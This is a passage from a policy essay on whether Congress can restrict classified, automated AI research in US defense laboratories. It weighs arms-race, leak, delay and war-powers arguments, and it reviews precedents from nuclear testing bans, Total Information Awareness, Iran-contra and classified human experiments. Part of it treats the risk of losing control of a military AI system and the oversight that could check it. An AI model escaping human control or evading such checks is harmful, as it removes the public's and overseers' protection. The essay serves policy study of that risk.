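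This reply is much less complete if the rival will continue whatever the United States does. Suppose that it will. If the rival loses control of its system, the result is a disaster whether or not there was an American program, so the American decision matters only if the rival keeps control. Let V be the harm from a rival with a decisive advantage, and D the harm from losing control of an American system. Let p be the chance that the American program loses control, and w the chance that it prevents the rival's advantage if it doesn't. Abstaining costs V. Running the program costs, on average,

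p × D + (1 − p) × (1 − w) × V

When p is 10 percent and w is 50 percent, running the program is better if D is less than 5.5 times V. If p rises to 30 percent, D has to be less than about 2.2 times V. The numbers are invented, but they show where people disagree. Someone who thinks that loss of control would kill everyone will put D far above V and abstain even against a determined rival. Someone who expects a bad but recoverable accident will probably want the program.

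Most research limits fall somewhere between abstaining from a program and running it freely, though. Suppose a permit system with serious testing cut p from 10 percent to 3 percent, while the delay cut w from 50 percent to 40 percent. The regulated program would then be better than the unregulated one whenever D is more than about 1.9 times V. The existence of a determined rival is therefore a much better argument against a ban than against a permit system.

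The argument also depends on judging the rival correctly. In the late 1950s American analysts predicted a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles that never appeared. Western agencies underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program, and grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. NSPM-11 makes foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection, which should improve these judgments. But an agency that wants its own program has a reason to assume the worst about the rival's.

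### Leaks and delay

Oliver North, the White House aide at the center of the Iran-contra affair, told Congress in 1987 that the administration had kept its secret arms sales to Iran from lawmakers partly because lawmakers leak. Leaks are a more serious worry for AI than for most weapons, because a useful training method may fit in one sentence, and a briefing detailed enough for an overseer to judge the research may give the method away. Members of Congress are also hard to punish for leaking, because the Constitution protects what they say in legislative proceedings. The Supreme Court held that this protection covered Senator Mike Gravel when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record in 1971.

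But the Pentagon Papers had already leaked from a defense contractor, and most of the largest known leaks since then have also come from the executive branch and its contractors. Chelsea Manning was an Army analyst, Edward Snowden worked for an NSA contractor and Jack Teixeira served in the Air National Guard. When North himself complained about leaks on the 1985 interception of the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*, *Newsweek* named him as a source for its own story. Congress has had failures too. In 2002 reporters learned of NSA intercepts soon after the agency's director described them to the intelligence committees in a closed session.

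A fair comparison of Congress and the executive branch would need the leak rate per person rather than a count of known cases, because millions of people hold clearances through executive agencies and contractors, while far fewer people in Congress see secrets. That rate is hard to measure because investigators rarely identify leakers. Officials also leak on purpose, and the law professor David Pozen argued in 2013 that the executive branch tolerates many leaks because it finds them useful.

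Adding overseers may increase the risk of a leak at one laboratory only slightly. Suppose 200 staff and contractors know the details, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18 percent. Adding 22 equally careful overseers raises it to about 20 percent, but if each overseer is ten times as likely to leak, it rises to about 34 percent. The laboratory could reduce the damage from a leak by telling most overseers only what the limit depends on, such as the compute used, the test results and the names of the people who approved each run. Few overseers would need the training methods, and probably none would need a copy of the model.

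Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the complaint about delay in a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, calling it "unacceptable" that the Pentagon runs on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He has a point about committees that take a year. But a two-week permit decision adds only about 15 percent to a three-month training run, and Congress can allow for emergencies. Under the surveillance law, for example, the attorney general may approve urgent wiretaps at once and apply to a court within seven days.

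### The president's power over the military and its secrets

The constitutional argument is the most far-reaching, because a president who accepted it could ignore a research limit that Congress had passed. It rests on Article II, which makes the president commander in chief. In September 2001 John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, concluded that decisions about how to use force against terrorism were "for the President alone".

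Lawyers usually begin with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. In a separate opinion that later courts adopted, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories.

1. Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized the act. The president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and whatever Congress can give him.
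2. Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden the act. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. Congress has opposed the act. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can prevail only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't restrict.

Congress funds defense AI research and hasn't forbidden automating it, so the hypothetical laboratory currently operates with either Congress's implied approval or its silence. If Congress passed a limit that named government developers, the president would have to claim a power that Congress can't restrict in order to exempt the laboratory.

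That claim would be hard to make about research. Under Article I, Congress raises armies, makes rules for the armed forces and controls spending from the Treasury, and it can't fund an army for more than two years at a time. Building a model in a data center seems closer to raising an army than to commanding one in battle.

Barron and Lederman (2008), in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, examined how presidents, Congress and the courts had handled such conflicts since 1789. They found that Congress had regulated the military throughout, sometimes during a war, and that presidents had mostly complied. The executive branch did not unequivocally claim a broad power to override these laws until 1950, and began to disregard them in practice only after 2001. The Supreme Court had never held that a statutory limit on the president's substantive war powers infringed his core authority as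 commander in chief. Prakash (2023) also argues that the Commander in Chief Clause gives presidents no exclusive authority over operations.

This is a minority view, as Barron and Lederman acknowledge. Most scholars of war powers think Congress can't direct military campaigns, and history alone doesn't settle the question. Since their article appeared, the Supreme Court has also ruled, in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), that the president could disregard a law about how passports describe people born in Jerusalem. But the Court relied on the president's power to recognize foreign governments, which has little to do with military research.

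Barron and Lederman do accept one firm restriction on Congress. They think the president must be able to supervise the armed forces, so Congress probably can't give distinctly military judgments to an official he doesn't control. A ban or compute cap mostly avoids this problem because Congress sets the rule itself. A permit office would be more open to challenge if it decided case by case which military research could proceed and the president couldn't supervise it.

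Judges might be a safer choice. The special court for intelligence surveillance already decides in secret whether executive branch applications meet a statute's requirements. But Barron and Lederman warn that such an arrangement is harder to defend the less it resembles an ordinary legal case. A judge could plausibly check whether a laboratory had met a written testing standard, but asking a judge to decide whether the research was wise would be much more doubtful.

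Presidents also claim control over secret information, and often cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had denied a security clearance to Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that a civil service board couldn't review the reasons for the denial. It also wrote that the president's authority over secret information comes from the Constitution and exists even without a law from Congress.

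Executive lawyers read that passage broadly, but the Court was deciding what an existing statute allowed the board to do. It said judges are reluctant to intervene in national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". A law giving named overseers access to AI research programs would be such a provision. A president could still object to it, and the Court didn't decide in *Egan* whether the objection would succeed.

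### Why courts seldom decide

A court may never rule on any of this, because a plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because they couldn't show that the government was intercepting their communications or was about to. Someone worried about a secret AI laboratory would have even less evidence of injury. Individual members of Congress usually can't sue either. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Court ruled that six members who challenged a law giving the president more power over spending had suffered no personal injury.

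Even a plaintiff with standing may be unable to get the evidence. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal without reading the report. When the report was declassified decades later, the families found evidence of poor maintenance and no details of the secret equipment on board.

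In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo detainee wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. Although journalists and a European court had already identified the country, the Supreme Court let the government block the testimony because the contractors' answers would officially confirm the location. So news reports about the hypothetical laboratory might not be enough for a lawsuit.

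Barron and Lederman expect the cases that do reach the courts to be mostly about individual rights. A secret training run may not affect any identifiable person's rights, so executive branch lawyers would probably make the final decision on whether it was legal.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the "supply chain risk" label reached judgment, but it was unusually public. Anthropic had refused to allow its model, Claude, to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's exclusion of Claude in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic could show the judges a $200 million contract and a public exclusion order, but no outsider would have such evidence about a secret laboratory.

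The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic could make it harder for companies to restrain a classified program. The statute defines supply chain risk to include the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court held 2–1 that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits this definition, even without a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The Pentagon might use the same reasoning to exclude a company that trained its model to refuse automated AI research.

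The matter isn't closed. In August a California court had set aside a parallel designation under a narrower statute, which requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will likely rehear the case, since that court has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

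### Whether agencies can police themselves

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, makes the best case for internal control in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). He argues that military AI should be governed by keeping people responsible for it through the chain of command, an approach experts in both parties have long supported. Commanders have access to the program and the authority to stop it, both of which outside overseers may lack. NSPM-11 takes this approach and also requires agencies to use "controllable" AI, which it defines by the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

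Some internal rules are useful too. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires people to approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions, and requires software teams to record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Records like these could help an inspector find out how much of a laboratory's work a model did.

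Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 priorities make it hard to rely on such rules. In the AI strategy memo of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth didn't define the term, and the memo is mostly about getting existing models into use. Still, a laboratory director choosing between finishing a run and stopping it for tests would know that Hegseth preferred finishing it.

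In the memo, Hegseth also told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which would include an internal limit on automated research. Project leaders must report how quickly they deploy AI, but the unclassified memo doesn't require them to report safety failures. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in "test and evaluation" now count as "operational risks".

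Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. If Congress exempted classified programs from a research limit, automated research in those programs would remain lawful, and a supplier that had signed such a contract could hardly object to it. The language would not cover research without a permit if Congress applied the limit to those programs, because that research would be unlawful.

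In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published a test of the Pentagon's internal controls. It surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 AI projects about the department's six "responsible AI" tenets. KJZZ reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow them, and that some projects were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and GAO did not study automated research, but the results are weak for controls that would have to replace outside oversight.

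The Pentagon has also cut its independent testing office. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office reduced from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active fast-track acquisition efforts.

The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including the bans on particular uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and governmentwide policy. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the directive covers the department's national security systems. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the officer doesn't have to notify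 Congress and that the waivers don't expire.

Horowitz and his co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, are sympathetic to NSPM-11, but they don't think the executive branch should be left to police itself. Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and he wants Congress to continue its oversight. Nguyen wants Congress to write the memo's assurance and accountability mechanisms into law.

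### When an exemption is justified

The risk of leaks justifies secret reporting to a small number of people, but it doesn't justify exempting the research, because a classified permit can contain the same compute cap and testing requirements as a public one. The risk of delay justifies a deadline for the permit office and an emergency procedure, though perhaps laboratories should still be barred from starting the largest runs until someone outside the laboratory has reviewed them.

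The constitutional argument might justify a narrow exception for decisions during military operations, such as how a commander uses a finished model, but not one for all classified research. If the president had exclusive power over that research, Congress couldn't restrict it, so no exemption would be needed.

Fear of a rival can justify a temporary waiver when there is evidence of a particular foreign program. The hardest case is a rival whose work is undetectable, because the evidence might arrive after the rival had won. Someone who thinks such a program is likely, and that an American laboratory would probably keep control of its own system, has a coherent argument for a full exemption. The argument requires both beliefs. If the American laboratory might well lose control, an undetectable rival is still a reason to work quickly, but not to drop the tests.

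The best argument for a full exemption would be that the Pentagon's internal controls are reliable, so an outside rule would add little. The Pentagon could strengthen that argument by filling the seven vacant posts and adopting its own limit on automated research, but the Barrier Removal Board could waive that limit unless Congress put it in a statute.

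## Laws that have restricted secret research before

Congress restricted secret government work at least four times between 1982 and 2003, and President Clinton did so by memorandum in 1997. Each rule had to bind officials who could hide what they were doing, though none concerned AI. One halted nuclear tests, and the halt continued after the legal ban ended. White House staff evaded another almost from the start.

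### Small nuclear weapons

In 1991 two analysts at Los Alamos proposed nuclear warheads with yields as low as ten tons of TNT, for use against smaller hostile states. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tons. The House Armed Services Committee argued that very small warheads would "blur the distinction between conventional and nuclear conflict" and doubted they would be useful when precise conventional bombs were available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads*.

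In 1993, Congress passed the Spratt-Furse provision, named after Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse. It declared a policy "not to conduct research and development which could lead to the production" of a new low-yield nuclear weapon, defined as one below five kilotons. The provision bound the Secretary of Energy, whose laboratories design every American warhead.

The law set a precise yield limit, but its phrase "could lead to" was imprecise. A physicist who models a very small nuclear explosion might be studying a terrorist's bomb, a new weapon, or a safety problem in an old warhead, and much of the physics is the same. Congress made exceptions for work on proliferation and on the safety and reliability of existing weapons, so whether a calculation was legal could depend on why someone did it.

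It's hard to say how much work the ban stopped, since its main effect would have been to keep studies from starting. It didn't apply to the existing arsenal, which already included bombs that crews could set to yields below five kilotons.

In 2003 the Bush administration asked for repeal of the ban on research into lower-yield nuclear weapons. Kucia reports in *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research* that the Pentagon claimed the law had "negatively affected" efforts to counter weapons of mass destruction. Officials also complained that scientists couldn't explore ideas freely when nobody knew where the ideas would lead. In remarks published by the American Institute of Physics, a senator who wanted to keep the ban replied that no nation had developed lower-yield weapons while it was in effect. Even if that was true, it would be difficult to show that an American law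 was the reason.

Congress mostly argued over where to draw the line between research and development. Senator Jack Reed wanted to permit research but forbid development engineering. Senator John Warner's alternative also permitted research, but allowed development engineering if Congress specifically authorized it. Warner's version passed 59 to 38, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves Research on New Nuclear Weapons*. In the debate published on GovInfo, Representative Ike Skelton said the House version authorized research while keeping the ban on development. The final act, which President Bush signed on November 24, 2003, repealed Spratt-Furse and kept Warner's requirement for specific authorization.

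Warner's line was workable because American warhead programs move through numbered phases. Phase 1 explores a concept, Phase 2 studies whether it is feasible, and Phase 3 is development engineering. Officials must formally decide to enter Phase 3, and the cost then rises steeply. Congress replaced a vague rule with a clear one, but the new rule applied later in the process.

After the repeal, Congress could still restrict weapons research by withholding money. The administration's next budget requested $27.6 million for a nuclear weapon that could burrow into the ground and $9 million for other advanced concepts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*. Congress refused to fund either as requested. In 2018 it voted publicly to authorize the W76-2, a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles of the kind Spratt and Furse had wanted to prevent. The Navy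 had deployed it by early 2020.

The same compromise would work poorly for automated AI research. Turning a finished warhead study into a warhead takes years of engineering and manufacturing, but a research run at the hypothetical laboratory might produce the successor model itself. If a permit were required only from "development" onward, the laboratory could have a working model before it needed to apply.

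### Nuclear tests since 1992

The 1992 Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, named after three senators, restricted nuclear tests, which are much easier to detect than AI research. The text that Senator Mark Hatfield offered in the Congressional Record barred the government from spending money provided by any act, for any year, on "a test of a nuclear explosive device" except as the amendment permitted.

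The amendment imposed a nine-month pause, then allowed up to 15 tests for the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and then banned underground tests after September 30, 1996. The Senate adopted it 68 to 26, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. The bill also required the president to report on the weapons that would stay in the stockpile and on plans for a test ban treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on October 2, nine days after the most recent US nuclear explosive test. Clinton extended the pause and conducted none of the 15 permitted tests.

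The permanent ban applied "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. An older version in the US Code (2018) adds that the prohibition would then be "lifted". India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, less than two years after the ban took effect. On a plain reading, the legal ban ended then. Presidents have continued the halt in testing as a matter of policy.

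The government had reasons to keep to the nuclear testing moratorium. When senators proposed changes in 1996, the Clinton administration warned that one amendment could derail the test ban negotiations, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary said the moratorium had contributed significantly to nonproliferation, according to the debate published on GovInfo. The weapons laboratories also received large sums for computer simulation and for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Such funding makes a limit easier to keep because it gives the people it restricts other work.

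Policymakers disagreed about what counted as a nuclear "test." Hydronuclear experiments release a tiny amount of nuclear energy, sometimes no more than a few pounds of TNT. A 1995 defense bill would have authorized a program of these experiments, and Senator James Exon moved to strike the provision (text at GovInfo). Clinton settled the policy that August by choosing a zero-yield standard, which bars American scientists from starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Since 1997, the laboratories have carried out subcritical experiments, which do not start such a reaction.

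The dispute returned on October 30, 2025, when President Trump announced he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests involved "noncritical explosions", not nuclear ones. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear explosive test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organization that runs the international monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with such a test.

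Seismographs can detect an ordinary underground nuclear explosion from another continent, so a president could hardly hide a return to full-scale testing. But DiNanno's accusation concerned a small, muffled explosion, which instruments may miss. If an AI research limit ended whenever a rival broke it, officials could similarly claim a breach based on secret evidence, and there would be no instrument like a seismograph to check the claim.

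### Total Information Awareness

A funding ban can also contain a loophole. Total Information Awareness was a program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology. Its researchers hoped to find terrorists by searching huge collections of records, including those of ordinary purchases and travel. In fiscal year 2003, DARPA was spending $137.5 million on research that could be used in the system and $10 million on combining the parts into a prototype, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*.

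Congress first demanded a report on Total Information Awareness by May 20, 2003. DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness that month, but the objections continued. Then senators discovered that the same office was planning an online market for bets on terrorist attacks. In September Congress ended the program's funding and ordered its parent office to close immediately. Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the opposition, said "The lights are out" in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

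Section 8131 of the defense spending act barred money from "this or any other Act", and it covered successor programs in any federal department as well as the individual components that DARPA had developed. But the same sentence of the law exempted "Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence" described in the classified annex, as the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) shows. Congress restricted the deployment of those tools, but not research on them, to lawful military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work that was wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

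Global Issues' *Congress Defunds Controversial 'Total Information' Program* described a ban on using the technology in any other program, evidently missing the exception. Secrecy News (2003) noticed it at once and warned that comparable data-mining research would continue. David Sobel, a privacy lawyer, told IEEE Spectrum that, for the government's data-mining projects, closing the office "drives them underground". The intelligence program that received the work had a secret budget, and most of the description of the work was also secret.

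In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that the program's major components had moved to a research office at the NSA under new code names, with the prototype renamed "Basketball". This did not require breaking the law, because Congress had publicly closed the program while secretly funding related work. A citizen reading section 8131 therefore could not tell how much had ended. Members of Congress could consult the annex, under the access rules for classified budget documents.

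### The Boland amendments

The head of the DARPA office was John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-contra affair. That affair is the clearest American case of officials evading a funding ban, although the ban applied to a secret operation rather than to research.

In the early 1980s the CIA was supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Edward Boland, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote a series of amendments to restrict the aid. The first, which the House passed 411 to 0 in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The administration said its purpose was to stop arms shipments to rebels in El Salvador, and the aid continued.

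Boland's stricter version became law in October 1984. It applied to spending that "would have the effect of supporting, directly or indirectly," military operations in Nicaragua, so officials could no longer justify such spending by stating a different purpose. It covered the CIA, the Defense Department and any other "agency or entity" involved in intelligence activities.

The administration found two ways around it. Staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, ran the support, and a lawyer for the president's intelligence oversight board advised that the law didn't cover the council. Oliver North, who managed the operation, used money that Congress hadn't appropriated. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million, private donors also contributed, and about $3.8 million came from the profits of the secret arms sales to Iran.

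When members of Congress asked about press reports in 1985, Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, assured them in writing that his staff were obeying the law. The operation became public in late 1986, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured a survivor, and a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales. A jury convicted Poindexter of five felonies, but an appeals court reversed the convictions because testimony he had given Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses. The Boland amendments carried no criminal penalty.

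The council's argument that the law did not cover it was weak, since its staff were running a covert war. But the argument held up long enough to help the council, because nobody outside the operation had the facts to challenge it.

### Experiments on people

Rules on human experiments are the closest precedent for an AI research limit that also binds secret programs. Most were first written for ordinary medical research, and President Clinton later tried to apply them, with extra safeguards, to classified work.

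During the Second World War, researchers connected with the atomic bomb project injected hospital patients with plutonium without their informed consent, to learn how the body retains it. The Albuquerque reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in 1993. In January 1994, President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, 14 private citizens led by the bioethicist Ruth Faden, to investigate federal experiments from 1944 to 1974. He ordered agencies to give the committee all relevant documents, including classified ones.

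Even with that order, the members struggled to find out what had happened. They and hundreds of federal staff searched hundreds of thousands of documents, many of them in collections with no obvious connection to radiation. Some important collections were missing, apparently because agencies had lost or destroyed them. The committee identified nearly 4,000 experiments but had only fragmentary data on most, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, so it examined eight categories of cases in detail. These included plutonium injections, research on prisoners and research on children that offered them no medical benefit.

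Most of the experiments were less alarming than the plutonium injections. The majority used small doses of radioactive tracers, which let doctors follow a substance through the body, and most of these studies probably caused no physical harm. But some studies raised children's lifetime risk of thyroid cancer by an amount that would be unacceptable today, and in several others patients died soon after receiving large doses. The government also secretly released radiation into the environment several hundred times for research.

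The committee found that officials recognized early on that research needed the subject's consent, but it found little evidence that researchers followed this principle except with healthy volunteers. In 1953, for example, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson adopted strict consent rules for experiments related to atomic, biological and chemical warfare, but his memorandum was top secret, and many of the researchers it was meant to govern never saw it. Officials withheld information not only for security but also because they feared embarrassment, lawsuits and public misunderstanding.

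Investigators had a presidential order, a staff and 18 months, but they could not reconstruct most of the experiments because agencies had kept poor records. An inspector might likewise be unable to reconstruct the hypothetical laboratory's work if the law allowed inspections but didn't require the laboratory to log its training runs.

The committee warned in 1995 that agencies could still carry out human research in secret and in some cases waive consent. Civilian agencies and the military already shared the 1991 Common Rule, a set of protections that requires approval by an institutional review board. The board reviews a study's risks and consent procedure before research starts, and at least one member must have no other tie to the institution. Classified research also had to follow the rule, as *Part 2* of the government's reply to the committee notes, but the rule had no special safeguards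 for it.

When Clinton issued the new protections, he recalled promising that the report would not be "left on the shelf to gather dust" (Clinton (1997), in *Statement on Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research*). In his memorandum of March 27, 1997, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997), he made several demands of agencies.

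- Researchers could not waive informed consent, and they had to tell subjects that the project was classified. They also had to name the sponsoring agency, with an exception for minimal-risk studies where the name could expose intelligence sources or methods.
- The review board had to include a nongovernmental member with a security clearance. Any member who opposed a project could appeal its approval to the agency's head and then to the White House science office, which could convene a board made up entirely of cleared outsiders.
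- The agency's head had to approve each project personally.
- Agencies had to count their classified projects and subjects every year, and the science office had to publish the totals.

The committee had wanted an independent panel of outside experts and citizens to approve every classified project, but Clinton required only one outsider on each board. He also stated that the memorandum gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. Senator John Glenn's stronger bill, S. 193, included criminal penalties and would have banned federal support for classified research that lacked board review, but it never became law.

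### What agencies did with the 1997 memorandum

Clinton gave agencies a year to write the new protections into their regulations and barred any agency that missed the deadline from doing classified human research. The Energy Department apparently still had not added them 18 years later. Its lawyers determined in June 2015 that Clinton's memorandum was "still in effect", and the Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Develop Notice 443.1* described the requirements as additional to those in the department's regulations. Read literally, the memorandum had barred the department from doing classified human research since 1998.

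The policy that followed, the Department of Energy's *Protection of Human Subjects in Classified Research* (2016), forbids consent waivers and shortened reviews, and bars current federal employees and site contractors from serving as the outside member. It applies at every level of classification to research that the department pays for, research at its institutions whoever pays, and research by its staff or contractors wherever they do it. Covering research that others pay for matters because other agencies sponsor nearly all of the department's classified human research, according to a 2015 memorandum quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy* (2016).

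The Department of Energy's 2016 policy weakened Clinton's 1997 memorandum in one respect. The memorandum required the head of the agency to approve each project personally, while the policy let a lower-ranking official approve projects and decide whether to brief the Secretary first. The department's *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2019), the order that replaced the policy, still cites the memorandum.

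Two of the department's annual lists are public because outsiders requested them. The fiscal year 2017 list included names such as "Moose Drool" and "Idaho Bailiff", and the Federation of American Scientists' *Classified Human Subjects Research Continues at DOE* (2018) counted a dozen entries. John Greenewald, who runs a document archive, requested the next list in March 2019 and received it on January 22, 2026, according to The Black Vault's *From Blue Dragon to Woodstock* (2026).

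That second list is a single page showing 11 open projects, all rated minimal risk. In the copy that the Department of Energy released, five of them list "N/A-Big Data" instead of the number of subjects. Clinton had asked for the number of people in each project, but at the time a human subject was usually someone a researcher met. A reporting duty for AI research could become outdated faster. For instance, if it counted "training runs", a laboratory that switched to continuous training might have nothing to report.

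The lists show that a department can report on secret research without revealing the secrets, but they aren't evidence that the reviews were good. It isn't clear whether the White House science office ever published totals for the whole government. An Army official responsible for overseeing human research told The Washington Times (2023) that the Defense Department's experiments were moral and lawful, but people who don't already trust the department have little reason to accept that assurance.

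The definition of research has caused a more serious dispute. In 2010 the advocacy group Physicians for Human Rights argued that CIA medical staff had experimented on prisoners by monitoring brutal interrogations and using the results to adjust the methods. The CIA denied doing human research. When agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, they excluded "authorized operational activities" that support intelligence, defense and other national security missions, and left each agency to decide which activities qualify.

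### How the hypothetical laboratory compares

These results depend partly on whether the forbidden activity produces an event that outsiders can detect, whether the rule defines the activity clearly, and whether Congress controls the money.

| Rule | Visible event | Definition | Control of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing amendment, 1992 | An explosion, if it is large enough | Clear except for the smallest experiments | Strong |
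| Spratt-Furse, 1993 | None for early studies | Clear yield limit, but vague about research | Strong |
| Total Information Awareness ban, 2003 | None | Broad, with a secret exception | Strong, but Congress funded the exception |
| Boland amendment, 1984 | None until the plane crash | Disputed as to which offices it covered | Weak, because money came from elsewhere |
| Human research memorandum, 1997 | None outside the project | Mostly borrowed from civilian rules | None |

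The limit on tests held up best, and it was the only one whose violation outsiders could usually detect themselves. But five cases are too few to prove much, and politics mattered in all of them.

The laboratory's work produces no sign as clear as an explosion, since chip deliveries and heavy electricity use could equally mean that analysts are running finished models. The nearest substitute is the permit in the clause proposed for the laboratory, a formal step like a warhead program's entry into Phase 3. An inspector could compare the permit's date with the computer logs if the laboratory has to keep them and can't edit them.

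Spratt-Furse shows the danger of defining a banned activity by what it might lead to. A ban on research that "could lead to" a more capable model would cover much of computer science, and the laboratory's director could fairly complain that nobody knew what was legal. The proposed clause depends on present conduct, namely who chooses and runs the experiments. It would still need protection against an "operational activities" exception, because a defense laboratory can describe almost anything it does as support for a mission.

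Control over funding may restrict AI research less than it restricted warhead research. If the laboratory's successor needs the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations from the earlier example, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the run would take about 33 million chip-hours, or around 140 days on 10,000 chips. Renting the chips at $3 an hour would cost the agency about $100 million, which a budget official might notice. But if the agency had already bought the chips for its analysts, the main extra cost would be electricity. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would be about $4 million, close to what the Contras received from the Iranian arms sales.

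Congress would do better to control chip time as well as money. It could require every agency with a large data center to account for its chip-hours by project, much as it accounts for its spending, and forbid unpermitted research no matter who supplies the computers. Otherwise, a friendly government or a company could lend computers to a classified laboratory, much as Saudi Arabia funded Oliver North's operation.

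The proposed clause also needs a rule about classified annexes. Congress could make exceptions valid only if a public law discloses each exception and its compute limit. A later Congress could repeal that rule, but it would have to do so openly.

In his memorandum, Clinton relied on each agency to write its own regulations, and the Energy Department still hadn't done so 18 years later. An AI research limit should therefore also bind agencies from a fixed date, whether or not they have written regulations, and the permit office's rules should apply until they do.

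## Legislative committees that oversee secret programs

The Boland amendments failed partly because members of Congress asked what the White House staff were doing and received a false answer. American law gives a few committees a right to information about secret work. Some of them could probably see the hypothetical laboratory's budget but might not recognize that the laboratory was breaking a research limit.

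### How Congress learns of secret work

The president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Congress first used that phrase in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and applied it to the intelligence agencies by statute in 1980. Agencies must also report significant failures and supply the information the committees request. But these duties are subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which gives agency heads room to delay or omit information. The law also doesn't require the committees' approval before an agency starts an activity.

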